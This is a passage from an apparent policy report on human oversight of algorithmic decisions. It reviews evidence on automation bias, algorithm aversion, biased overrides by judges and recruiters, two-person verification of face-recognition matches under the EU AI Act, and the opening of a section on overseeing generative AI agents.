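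They resisted overestimates less consistently. Workers investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those that it flagged by mistake. In other score ranges, an overestimate made little visible difference. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), which reports the researchers' later regression analysis, found a slight automation bias in cases where declining to investigate needed a supervisor's approval. The workers were thus better at avoiding errors of omission than errors of commission. This may be partly because missing an abused child is much worse than making an unnecessary visit.

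The workers may have ignored the tool altogether, in which case its faults could hardly have misled them. Something close to this happened in the Colorado agency that Eiermann and colleagues studied. Teams there discussed each report and reached a view before opening the score. When the score differed from their view, they usually explained it away, for example by saying that it gave too much weight to old history. Scores changed only two decisions in 207 reports. A team that dismisses every score it disagrees with avoids being misled but also loses the benefit of having its mistakes corrected.

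Allegheny's workers did use their tool. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have flagged, and afterwards 71%, while the overall share of investigations stayed at around 45%. They gave the score some weight but gave other evidence more. However, nothing suggests that they recognised the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected it if the screen had displayed the data behind each score. A worker can evidently protect a child from a wrong score without realising that the score is wrong, but the system then keeps producing wrong scores for others.

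"Wrong" here also means only that the tool displayed a different score from the one its model should have calculated. The study does not show that workers can spot the mistakes of a model that is working as designed, which are probably harder to see.

#### What the call workers had

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the working conditions, so they could only suggest reasons for the result. The most convincing is that the workers had independent information. They had heard the call, which the tool had not used, and they could open the original records, so they could still read a family's history when the tool treated it as zero.

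Radiologists in the mammography experiment also had independent evidence, but a mammogram needs interpretation, and a suggestion can change how an uncertain reader interprets it. A suggestion is much less likely to make someone read a record of three earlier investigations as an empty one. Overseers may be better at resisting wrong advice when they can check it against a fact than when they have only their own impression to compare it with.

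The workers also had experience deciding without a score, because the county had trained them before it introduced the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt whether people hired later would do as well. The workers had discretion too, and used it even when they needed a supervisor's signature. The tool gave no reasons for its scores, which may have helped by prompting workers to go back to the records.

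The task may also have mattered, because a hotline score is a forecast. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a right answer already exists. In forecasts of what people will do, they have more often found algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes.

Doctors with enough context can also resist AI advice. Mahdavi et al. (2026) found that cardiologists often rejected an AI's recommendations, mainly because it could not take account of a patient's history and other illnesses. But resistance can also leave errors uncorrected. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of cases of a serious narrowing of a heart valve. The AI identified every case, but seeing its advice hardly changed the cardiologists' reporting, especially among the most experienced.

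The benefits officer resembles a call worker if she opens the tax record and knows how to read it. If she sees only the algorithm's summary, she has even less to go on than the radiologists.

### How far the laboratory results carry

The experiments differ in how often the advice was wrong, how well people did when it was wrong, and whether researchers measured what people would have done without advice.

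| Task | Share of advice that was wrong | Correct answers when advice was wrong | Correct answers to those cases unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 30% after the first ten | 20% | Not measured |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 30% after the first ten | 46% | Not measured |
| Heart sounds, last block | 100% | 58% | Higher, measured in one group |
| Knee scans | 9% | 67% | 77% |
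| Lung pathology | 2% | At most 23% | At most 33% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because someone guessing at random would get half of the heart sounds right but far fewer of the mammograms.

Laboratory percentages are poor predictions for any particular workplace because the tasks differ from real work. Participants in the heart-sound study had no patient to examine, no vital signs and nobody to harm. The missing information probably made them defer more than they would in a clinic, and Allegheny's results support this. The lack of consequences could have made them careless, but they were also free of the interruptions and fatigue of a ward. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, found that time pressure did not make 28 pathology experts abandon correct estimates more often,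 but it seemed to move them further towards bad advice when they did follow it. These differences do not explain away the effect itself, which appears in several tasks and with both real and simulated systems.

**Experiments can include more AI errors than a real system would make.** A deployed system that was wrong 30% of the time, or always, would not last long. High error rates exaggerate the total harm, as in the lung pathology trial. They probably do not exaggerate how readily people accept a given error, because participants who see many mistakes have more chances to become suspicious. A more serious problem is that experimenters can attach wrong advice to easy cases, whereas real systems tend to fail on cases that people also find difficult. Working alone, the knee clinicians were right about 88% of the time on cases the AI got right and 77% on cases it got wrong. Planted errors can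 therefore make wrong advice look more damaging than it is, and make overseers look better at catching errors than they will be in practice.

Of the 48 "physicians" who classified heart sounds, 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference to their results, though a difference could easily go undetected in a sample that small. In the mammography and knee studies, experience clearly reduced deference without eliminating it. An employer can fairly object to judging senior doctors by how often students catch wrong recommendations, but it cannot assume that seniority solves the problem, particularly if its reviewers are junior.

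The mammography and language-model trials did not compare doctors' performance with and without AI, so they cannot show that AI makes doctors worse. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs that comparison, and the knee study suggests that the result can favour the system even when it sometimes misleads doctors. A regulator who relies on doctors to catch the system's errors needs to know how often they catch them. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating for only 45.5% of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion, which is too low to make them a reliable check on the system, however they would have scored alone.

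## Overrides that make decisions worse or more biased

An officer who is good at resisting an algorithm's wrong recommendations may also resist its correct ones. Suppose the algorithm correctly recommends paying a self-employed applicant, but the officer refuses the claim because she thinks self-employed people hide income. The applicant would have been better off without an overseer. The AI Act's clause on automation bias does not cover this failure.

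### Two ways to reject good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give an algorithm's advice less weight than it deserves, or less weight than the same advice from a person. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people became less willing to rely on a statistical model after watching it make forecasts, even if they had seen it outperform a human. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

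Selective adherence means following advice that fits one's existing views and rejecting advice that does not. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). The 904 participants in one experiment were more likely to follow advice that matched group stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear in a repeat of the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm for checking childcare benefits had made officials wary.

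An officer who adheres selectively and distrusts the self-employed will accept recommendations to refuse them payment and override recommendations to pay them. An officer with automation bias would accept both kinds of recommendation, and one with algorithm aversion would give little weight to either.

Researchers may not be able to tell from the agency's records which of these is happening, so they again need to know what people would have decided without advice. People are adhering selectively if welcome advice pushes them further in the direction they already leaned and unwelcome advice does not push them back.

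### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, included a group without AI in a large experiment on discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes. They also played a game in which each received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

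The researchers used the results to train AI systems that predicted who would make a good worker or borrower. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" systems used neither.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 worked without AI, 474 saw grades from a fair system and 477 saw grades from a generic one. A recruiter earned four units for each sum that one of her chosen applicants got right, and a lender kept what one of his borrowers repaid. Everyone with a system could see which characteristics it favoured. The researchers also told users of the generic systems that relying on them could lead to discrimination.

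The professionals made little use of either kind of system. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps above the other's, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair and generic systems equally often.

The Commission's summaries give different impressions of this result. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that they were "just as likely to follow advice" from an unfair system as from a fair one. Both statements are true, but someone who read only the later summary might think the professionals had deferred to the AI.

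Ignoring the advice cost them money. The researchers' longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), compares the applicants they chose with the ones the systems recommended:

| Who chose the applicants | Average repayment on a loan of 100 | Average correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with a fair system | 107.2 | 59.9 |
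| The fair systems alone | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Professionals with a generic system | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| The generic systems alone | 119.8 | 64.8 |

The professionals did about as well as if they had picked applicants at random. The table probably overstates how well the systems perform, because the researchers did not test them on a separate group of applicants. Recruiters also lost little by ignoring the fair system, since the average applicant completed 61 sums.

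Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, choosing the woman over a comparable man about 54% of the time. This preference disappeared among users of the fair systems. Users of the generic systems instead favoured men, and Italian applicants were also disadvantaged. The longer report's summary describes a new bias against women, but its results section describes only a smaller bias against men. Either way, the professionals followed too little of the generic systems' advice to earn more, but enough for its bias to affect their choices.

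Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the low reliance to algorithm aversion. They may be right, but nobody in the experiment received advice from a person, so the professionals may have been reluctant to take advice from anyone.

The evidence for selective adherence is mixed. Professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred women or Italians chose them more often. But these preferences influenced choices about as much with AI as without it, including when the AI system was fair. However, the systems that favoured men influenced male professionals more than female ones, as selective adherence would predict.

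The professionals also had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to follow it than those who did not. Users of the generic systems rated them no less fair than others rated the fair systems, even though the researchers had explained the difference. This is discouraging for a law that depends on overseers staying aware of their biases.

### Danish recruiters

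Overriding can also make outcomes more equal. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), Kaya and Bogers studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first offered them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can check or skip.

Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They divided the proportion of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same proportion for men. A ratio below 1 means that recruiters were less likely to contact women than men.

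| How candidates were selected | Ratio of women's chances to men's |
|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations, with no human review | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |
| Their contacts from the list | 0.79 |
| Their contacts from searching afterwards | 0.88 |

The best evidence that review helped comes from the vacancies where recruiters checked the list. For those vacancies, the software's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71, and the people recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.79. Both ratios cover the same vacancies, so differences between jobs cannot explain the improvement.

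The comparison between 0.85 and 0.81 is less convincing, because recruiters chose which lists to check. If the software's ratio was 0.71 for the vacancies they checked and 0.70 overall, it must have been roughly 0.68 for those they skipped. The checked vacancies therefore seem to have been more balanced from the start, which could explain much of the difference.

Recruiters at Jobindex may have done better than the Joint Research Centre's professionals because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender. The professionals could see each applicant's gender and nationality. Hiding gender makes it harder to act on a preference for men. Neither study tested this explanation, and CVs can contain other clues to gender.

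The Danish figures also cover only whom recruiters contacted, and employers may have undone the improvement when they hired. They don't show whether recruiters contacted the best people. The overall ratio hides large differences between occupations. Recruiters contacted men disproportionately often for childcare jobs and women disproportionately often for executive jobs.

### Judges and risk scores

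Many American courts give judges a score estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending or missing a court date, along with a recommendation that judges can usually override. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded that the effects of these tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

Virginia's judges use risk scores in sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. According to the 2019 version of the paper, this was partly because judges were lenient to young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

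A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding on bail. It made release without a money payment the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could override that default. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges were more likely to override it for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also changed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed counties. Both patterns increased racial disparities in bail, and the difference between counties would have done so even if every judge had treated Black and white defendants alike.

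Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people working in pretrial services and courts across the United States, notes that pretrial officers, as well as judges, can override scores. A judge may therefore receive a recommendation that an officer has already changed.

Randomised evidence from Dane County, Wisconsin, is more favourable to judges. Kosuke Imai and colleagues had a judge see risk scores in a randomly chosen set of bail cases but not in the others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023) reports that the scores had little overall effect on decisions, with some evidence that they made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

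In a later analysis, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues found that the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail, and that following it automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge. Following it automatically would also have imposed unnecessary cash bail on non-white defendants more often than on white ones, so a judge who often departs from such a score is doing the job properly.

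### People plus AI against the better of the two

Whether overriding helps on average depends largely on whether the person or the AI is better at the task, according to the review mentioned earlier, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

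People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but adding people lowered performance when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One team's experiments illustrate the pattern. The AI was equally accurate at two tasks, but people were much better at one of them:

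| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People were 14 percentage points more accurate at spotting fake reviews with the AI than without it. But they were four points less accurate than the AI alone, so using them as a check on the AI made its decisions worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the earlier formula for errors after review, in which overrides help only if more than half of them are right.

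A 2026 update covers generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only the 171 of 1,955 comparisons that included AI alone.

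Some researchers think these results are too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants were told the right answers. People and AI together tended to do better in those conditions, particularly when the AI also explained its advice. The evidence is tentative, because no experiment varied only the feedback. It is also of little help to a benefits agency, whose officers seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong.

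How people and AI work together also matters. In more than 95% of the systems in the first meta-analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, as the benefits officer does. Berger and colleagues point out that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements often gives better results. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models outperformed either alone, because people and machines made different errors. Human judgement can add useful information even when the person is less accurate than the machine, but much of that information is lost when one person has to decide, case by case, whether to overrule the AI.

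### Mercy, context and dignity

A legislator could accept all of this and still require a human decision-maker for reasons other than accuracy. Virginia's judges are the best example. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because young people are less to blame for what they do. A judge who departs from the score for that reason is applying a principle that the score leaves out, but her decision will look like a mistake in a study that measures only reoffending.

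The Kentucky overrides made outcomes harsher than the recommendation, so mercy cannot justify them. Judges might have known something about particular defendants that the score did not reflect. That would explain the racial difference only if they had unfavourable information more often about Black defendants than about white defendants with similar records and the same risk level. This is possible, but a court that relies on this explanation should be able to identify the information.

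The overrides in the Joint Research Centre experiment are even harder to defend by appealing to context, because the professionals had no relevant information that the generic systems lacked. In interviews afterwards, participants said that they were better than AI at assessing "soft" qualities, such as how someone performs in a job interview. They may be right, but the experiment could not test this because it reduced the job interview to a score. Mercy is also less appropriate in hiring than in sentencing, since a recruiter who does one applicant a favour turns another away.

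The argument from dignity depends least on whether oversight improves decisions. A defendant may be entitled to a hearing from someone who can understand her circumstances, even if hearings do not make decisions more accurate. But it is hard to see how a hearing respects her dignity if the judge is more willing to override a lenient recommendation because she is Black. Removing the judge would not necessarily help, since the algorithm may also discriminate, as the score in Wisconsin would have.

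These arguments can justify giving someone the power to override, but not every use of it. Leniency toward the young is defensible if young Black and young white defendants both receive it. A court or agency can check this by comparing people with the same recommendation and similar files to see who benefits from overrides and who is harmed.

If overrides are unequal, the remedy depends on their direction. Extending lenient overrides to more people would usually be better than abolishing them, which would make treatment more equal only by making it harsher for those who now benefit. Harsh overrides are easier to restrict. The benefits agency could let officers change a refusal to a payment alone, but require a second opinion before they change a payment to a refusal. That would protect the self-employed applicant whose claim the algorithm was right to approve. It would not help another self-employed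 applicant whose claim the algorithm wrongly refused, if the officer is lenient only with people she trusts.

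## Verification by two people

The AI Act requires verification by two people only for remote biometric identification, in which software compares people's faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. According to the European Commission's text of Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

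The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exemption could remove the rule where people need it most. The rule would still cover, for example, a stadium that checks visitors' faces against a list of banned fans, if other laws allow such checks.

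According to the Act's preamble, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and automatically logging both verifications may be enough. "Separately" could therefore mean that each person forms an independent view, or only that the log contains a verification from each.

### What a second check should add

Suppose the stadium's software wrongly matches 100 visitors to banned fans. A guard compares the photos and wrongly confirms 40 of the matches. If a second guard is equally accurate and her mistakes are unrelated to his, she wrongly confirms 40% of those 40. The stadium then turns away 16 innocent visitors instead of 40.

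An error rate of 40% is realistic for difficult comparisons. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes an Australian experiment in which people reviewed lists of candidates produced by face recognition software and chose the wrong person 40% of the time. Passport officers who used such software at work did no better than students, but specially trained examiners did better. Article 14(5)'s requirement that the reviewers be competent therefore matters as much as the number of reviewers.

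Better photos improve accuracy considerably. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) cites one test in which people were right 89.9% of the time with well-lit, front-facing photos, and another in which they were right 66% of the time with more varied poses and lighting. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) puts the usual error rate at 10–20% even in ideal conditions, including among professionals.

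Requiring two confirmations also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each guard wrongly rejects 20% of correct matches, and their mistakes are again unrelated, 36% of the banned fans whom the software spots will get in, compared with 20% under a single guard. A stadium may accept that, but police looking for an armed suspect may not, which is probably the best argument for the exemption.

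### When each relies on the other

Social loafing is the drop in individual effort when people share responsibility for a task. If each guard relaxes because the other is also checking, and wrongly confirms 55% of false matches instead of 40%, both will confirm about 30 of the 100. One conscientious guard would confirm 40, so adding a second still helps, but it spares about 10 innocent visitors instead of 24.

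In this example, each guard catches 45 false matches instead of 60, a drop of 25%. In Cymek's (2018) *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, participants monitored an automated process while doing other tasks. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner, and expected the researchers to evaluate only the team, also found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. The two partners' combined results were no better than those of one person working alone.

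Even after such a drop, two guards would still catch more than one, because a guard working alone misses so much. A partner adds less when the first checker already catches most errors. If each person's catch rate falls by 25% and their mistakes are unrelated, two people do no better than one once a person working alone catches about 89% of errors.

Earlier experiments had already cast doubt on whether a partner helps. Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on a simulated flight. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the computer failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either figure. However, the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so they may have been too busy to help.

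Researchers in Germany then used simulated control-room tasks to measure how often people checked automation (Domeinski and colleagues, 2007; Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*). In both experiments, people who thought a crewmate was monitoring the same automation checked it less often and were more likely to miss its failures. But neither study compared the combined performance of a pair with that of one person.

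Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, made that comparison with 36 participants, who each had 144 opportunities to check the automation. People working alone made 112 full checks on average, and people with a partner made 85. Together, partners covered 125 of the 144 opportunities, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. If both partners had checked as often as people did alone, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137.

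Telling people that someone will look at their individual results seems to help. In the 2013 experiment, participants who expected individual feedback reduced their effort less. In Cymek's 2018 experiment, such participants monitored about as well as people working alone, and as pairs they found more failures than individuals did.

#### Seeing the first person's answer

Loafing also depends on whether the second person sees the first person's decision. In a chemical-plant simulation by Cymek and Manzey, second inspectors who saw a highly reliable partner's ratings checked much less than people working alone, and found fewer defects. Second inspectors who could not see the ratings did not check less.

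*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) repeated the comparison with a single task. Participants searched simulated mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in one image in ten. When second inspectors could not see the first inspector's marks, pairs found 70.9% of the letters, compared with 39.8% for people working alone. Two people working independently would have found about 65%, so there was no sign of loafing.

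In the other half of the study, second inspectors saw marks they believed came from their partner. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session and then stopped. These inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. Yet after the marks stopped, pairs still found 67% of the letters, compared with 36% for people working alone. Neither of the study's two arrangements for pairs was clearly better. The participants had nothing else to do, which may be why they slackened less than those in the chemical-plant simulation. A guard who is also watching a crowd and answering a radio is more like the chemical-plant operators.

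A person who checks an AI system's output is already the second to examine the case, after the system. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot appeared to have inspected and marked. The robot made no mistakes at first but later missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone.

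The two groups spent about the same time on each board and looked at about the same share of its surface. Cymek and colleagues think the students working after the robot may have looked at the defects without taking them in. If so, a stadium could not detect this inattention by timing its guards. Under Article 14(5), both guards check a result the software has already produced, so each may be less attentive even if neither sees the other's answers.

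### When both make the same mistake

Two people can also work hard in separate rooms and still make mistakes about the same faces. Suppose 30 of the 100 falsely matched visitors look so much like a banned fan that any guard would confirm the match. Each guard also wrongly confirms 10 of the other 70, and those mistakes are unrelated. Each guard still confirms 40 false matches, as in the first example, but both guards now confirm about 31 of the same ones, including all 30 lookalikes and one or two others.

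Face recognition is likely to produce this pattern because the software searches a database for the people who most resemble the person on camera. A larger database is more likely to contain a close lookalike. Stricter settings should produce fewer false matches, but the remaining ones may be harder for reviewers to reject. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that reviewers' ability to detect false matches depends on the algorithm and its security configuration.

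Shared errors can remove much of the benefit of combining people's judgments. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people diagnosing cancer without AI were right 67.8% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, a majority vote of three would have been right 75.6% of the time. Combining their actual diagnoses gave only 70.5%. The groups existed only in the data, so nobody could have relied on a colleague, and shared errors alone removed about two-thirds of the expected gain.

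Using AI made people's errors less alike in that experiment, perhaps because it corrected mistakes many of them would have made. But an overseer matters most when the AI is wrong, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond AI advice* that people tend to be wrong in the same cases. They combined existing data from ten sets of tasks, including diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In their proposed method, a person and an AI system judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

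Verification by two people was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. When the first person correctly disagreed with the AI, the second person still sided with the AI 53% of the time. The second person had not seen the AI's answer, so they must have made the same mistake independently.

Article 14(5) should handle such cases better than a tie-break does, because either guard can block a match by refusing to confirm it. But one of them still has to notice the mistake. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) makes the same point about eye scans, where arbitration can correct an AI's error only if the human readers do not share it.

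### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital and published the results in *BMJ Quality & Safety*. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses they observed, but only 36 (1%) were double-checked independently. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose she had worked out.

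Doses that received a required double check were not significantly less likely to involve an error than doses for which nurses skipped the check or didn't finish it. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, though nurses may have done this when they had more time or were already being careful. In interview studies that Cymek reviews, health workers said they felt less responsible for a shared check, neglected it under time pressure and deferred to senior colleagues.

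Breast screening is closer to checking AI output, because in many countries two radiologists read every mammogram. Some studies in Cymek's review found that double reading detected slightly more cancers, while others found no difference or a gain outweighed by false alarms. One found that detection was marginally better, but false alarms slightly more common, when the second radiologist could not see the first one's result.

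Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied what second readers do when they can see the first reader's marks, in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms of 220 women after either another radiologist or a commercial AI system had marked them. With each breast counted separately, the first readers missed cancers 52 times, and the second readers found 20 of those. But the second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the first readers had marked, so the second reading raised the share of cancers found only from 86% to 88%. It was more useful against false alarms, removing 193 of 394 while adding 55.

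Second readers of mammograms had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first reading when it came from the AI as when it came from a colleague. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reading was the AI's or a colleague's. If guards behave similarly, a false match may become more convincing once a colleague has confirmed it, which would be a reason to show the second guard only the software's match. The evidence comes from a single hospital, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI.

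#### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether every scan needs two human readers. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The radiologists could see the AI's score.

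This reduced the number of human readings by 44%, and more cancers were found, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. The researchers later counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds, some of which screening may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, so saving radiologists' time did not lead to more missed cancers.

MASAI is good evidence that an AI system and one radiologist can replace two radiologists on most scans. The AI group still had two readers for the riskiest scans, so the trial does not show that the second radiologist was useless. A benefits agency could similarly reserve its second officer for refusals and other decisions that do the most harm when wrong. The stadium can drop fewer second checks, because every match that reaches its guards is already an alarm.

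### Police face matching

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six trials of live facial recognition by London's Metropolitan Police and published their report in 2019. The system compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and officers judged whether each match was credible before colleagues stopped anyone.

Of the 42 matches that Fussey and Murray could analyse, officers rejected 16 and tried to act on 26. They lost four people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person. Even if all 16 rejections were correct, officers caught only 16 of the 30 known false matches (53%) before a stop. They found the other 14 errors by checking people's identities in the street, which gave them information that was not in the photos.

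In several American cases, police had a second person confirm a match, and both checks were wrong. In 2018, a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. A state police search linked a blurry image from the shop's camera to an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams. Detroit police then showed six photos, including his, to a security contractor who had watched the recording but had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams, and police arrested him in January 2020 for a crime he had not committed.

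The contractor's choice did not independently confirm the software's match, because the software had searched for a face like the thief's and she then chose the face most like the thief's. An eyewitness can make the same mistake. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after face recognition produced her photo and the victim picked it out of a set. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant.

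The New York Times reported a similar case in 2025. New York police arrested Trevis Williams after software suggested him as a possible match and the victim identified his photo. He was about eight inches taller and about 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. The police could have found the difference in height by checking his recorded height, but not by looking at the photo a second time.

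Detroit changed its rules in 2024 when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. Police there may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or because a witness picked that person from a photo line-up held directly after such a result. They need independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime. This protects better against shared errors than Article 14(5) does, because two officers could satisfy that article by looking at the same pair of photos.

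### Separate checks and second signatures

A double check is weakest when the second person only countersigns the first person's decision. The second guard opens a match that her colleague has already confirmed, sees his name and adds her own. She knows what he decided, and if the stadium evaluates the guards only as a team, she has little reason to check the match herself. The log would contain two verifications, and a regulator would have to decide whether they were separate.

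A better arrangement would send the match to both guards at the same time and lock each answer before either guard could see the other's. The evidence for hiding the first answer is mixed, but doing so adds little work where two people have to check anyway. The evidence for tracking individual results is stronger, though it comes from short laboratory tasks. The AI Act already requires these systems' logs to identify the people who verified a match, so the stadium would only need to record each guard's decision and use it to give them feedback.

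None of this would stop both guards from confirming a close lookalike. To avoid that mistake, at least one of them needs other information, such as the banned fan's height or the name on the visitor's ticket. Combining independent judgements of a face can still help when the people making them are skilled. In one test of forensic face examiners, averaging several examiners' ratings was substantially more accurate than relying on one examiner. Combining one examiner with the best algorithm was more accurate than combining two examiners.

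Separate answers also help the stadium find the guards' errors. Whenever the guards disagree about a match, one of them is wrong, and a supervisor can check the visitor's identity to find out which. If they almost never disagree, she should also check some of the matches that both confirmed, because both guards may have made the same mistake.

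## Oversight of generative AI and autonomous agents

Most oversight rules suit work in which a person can accept or reject a single output, as when a guard verifies a face match or a benefits officer reviews a recommendation to refuse a claim. Newer systems write long documents or carry out whole tasks, and it is much less clear what a person would have to examine to review them effectively.

Suppose the benefits agency buys a language model that reads everything on file about an applicant and writes a six-page summary. The officer can catch a misstated income by checking the payslips, but she can't catch a missing fact just by reading the summary, because nothing in it points to the omission. The summary also doesn't give her a single answer to overrule. She can correct one paragraph and miss a mistake in the next, so the agency could log an "override" and still send out a wrong decision.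 The writing may mislead her too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took fluent prose, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that a chatbot's answer was accurate.

### From one output to a stream of actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The paper draws on records of how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. An agent at the benefits agency might look up a tax record, email a former employer, update the file, draft a letter and schedule a payment, choosing each step based on the result of the one before.

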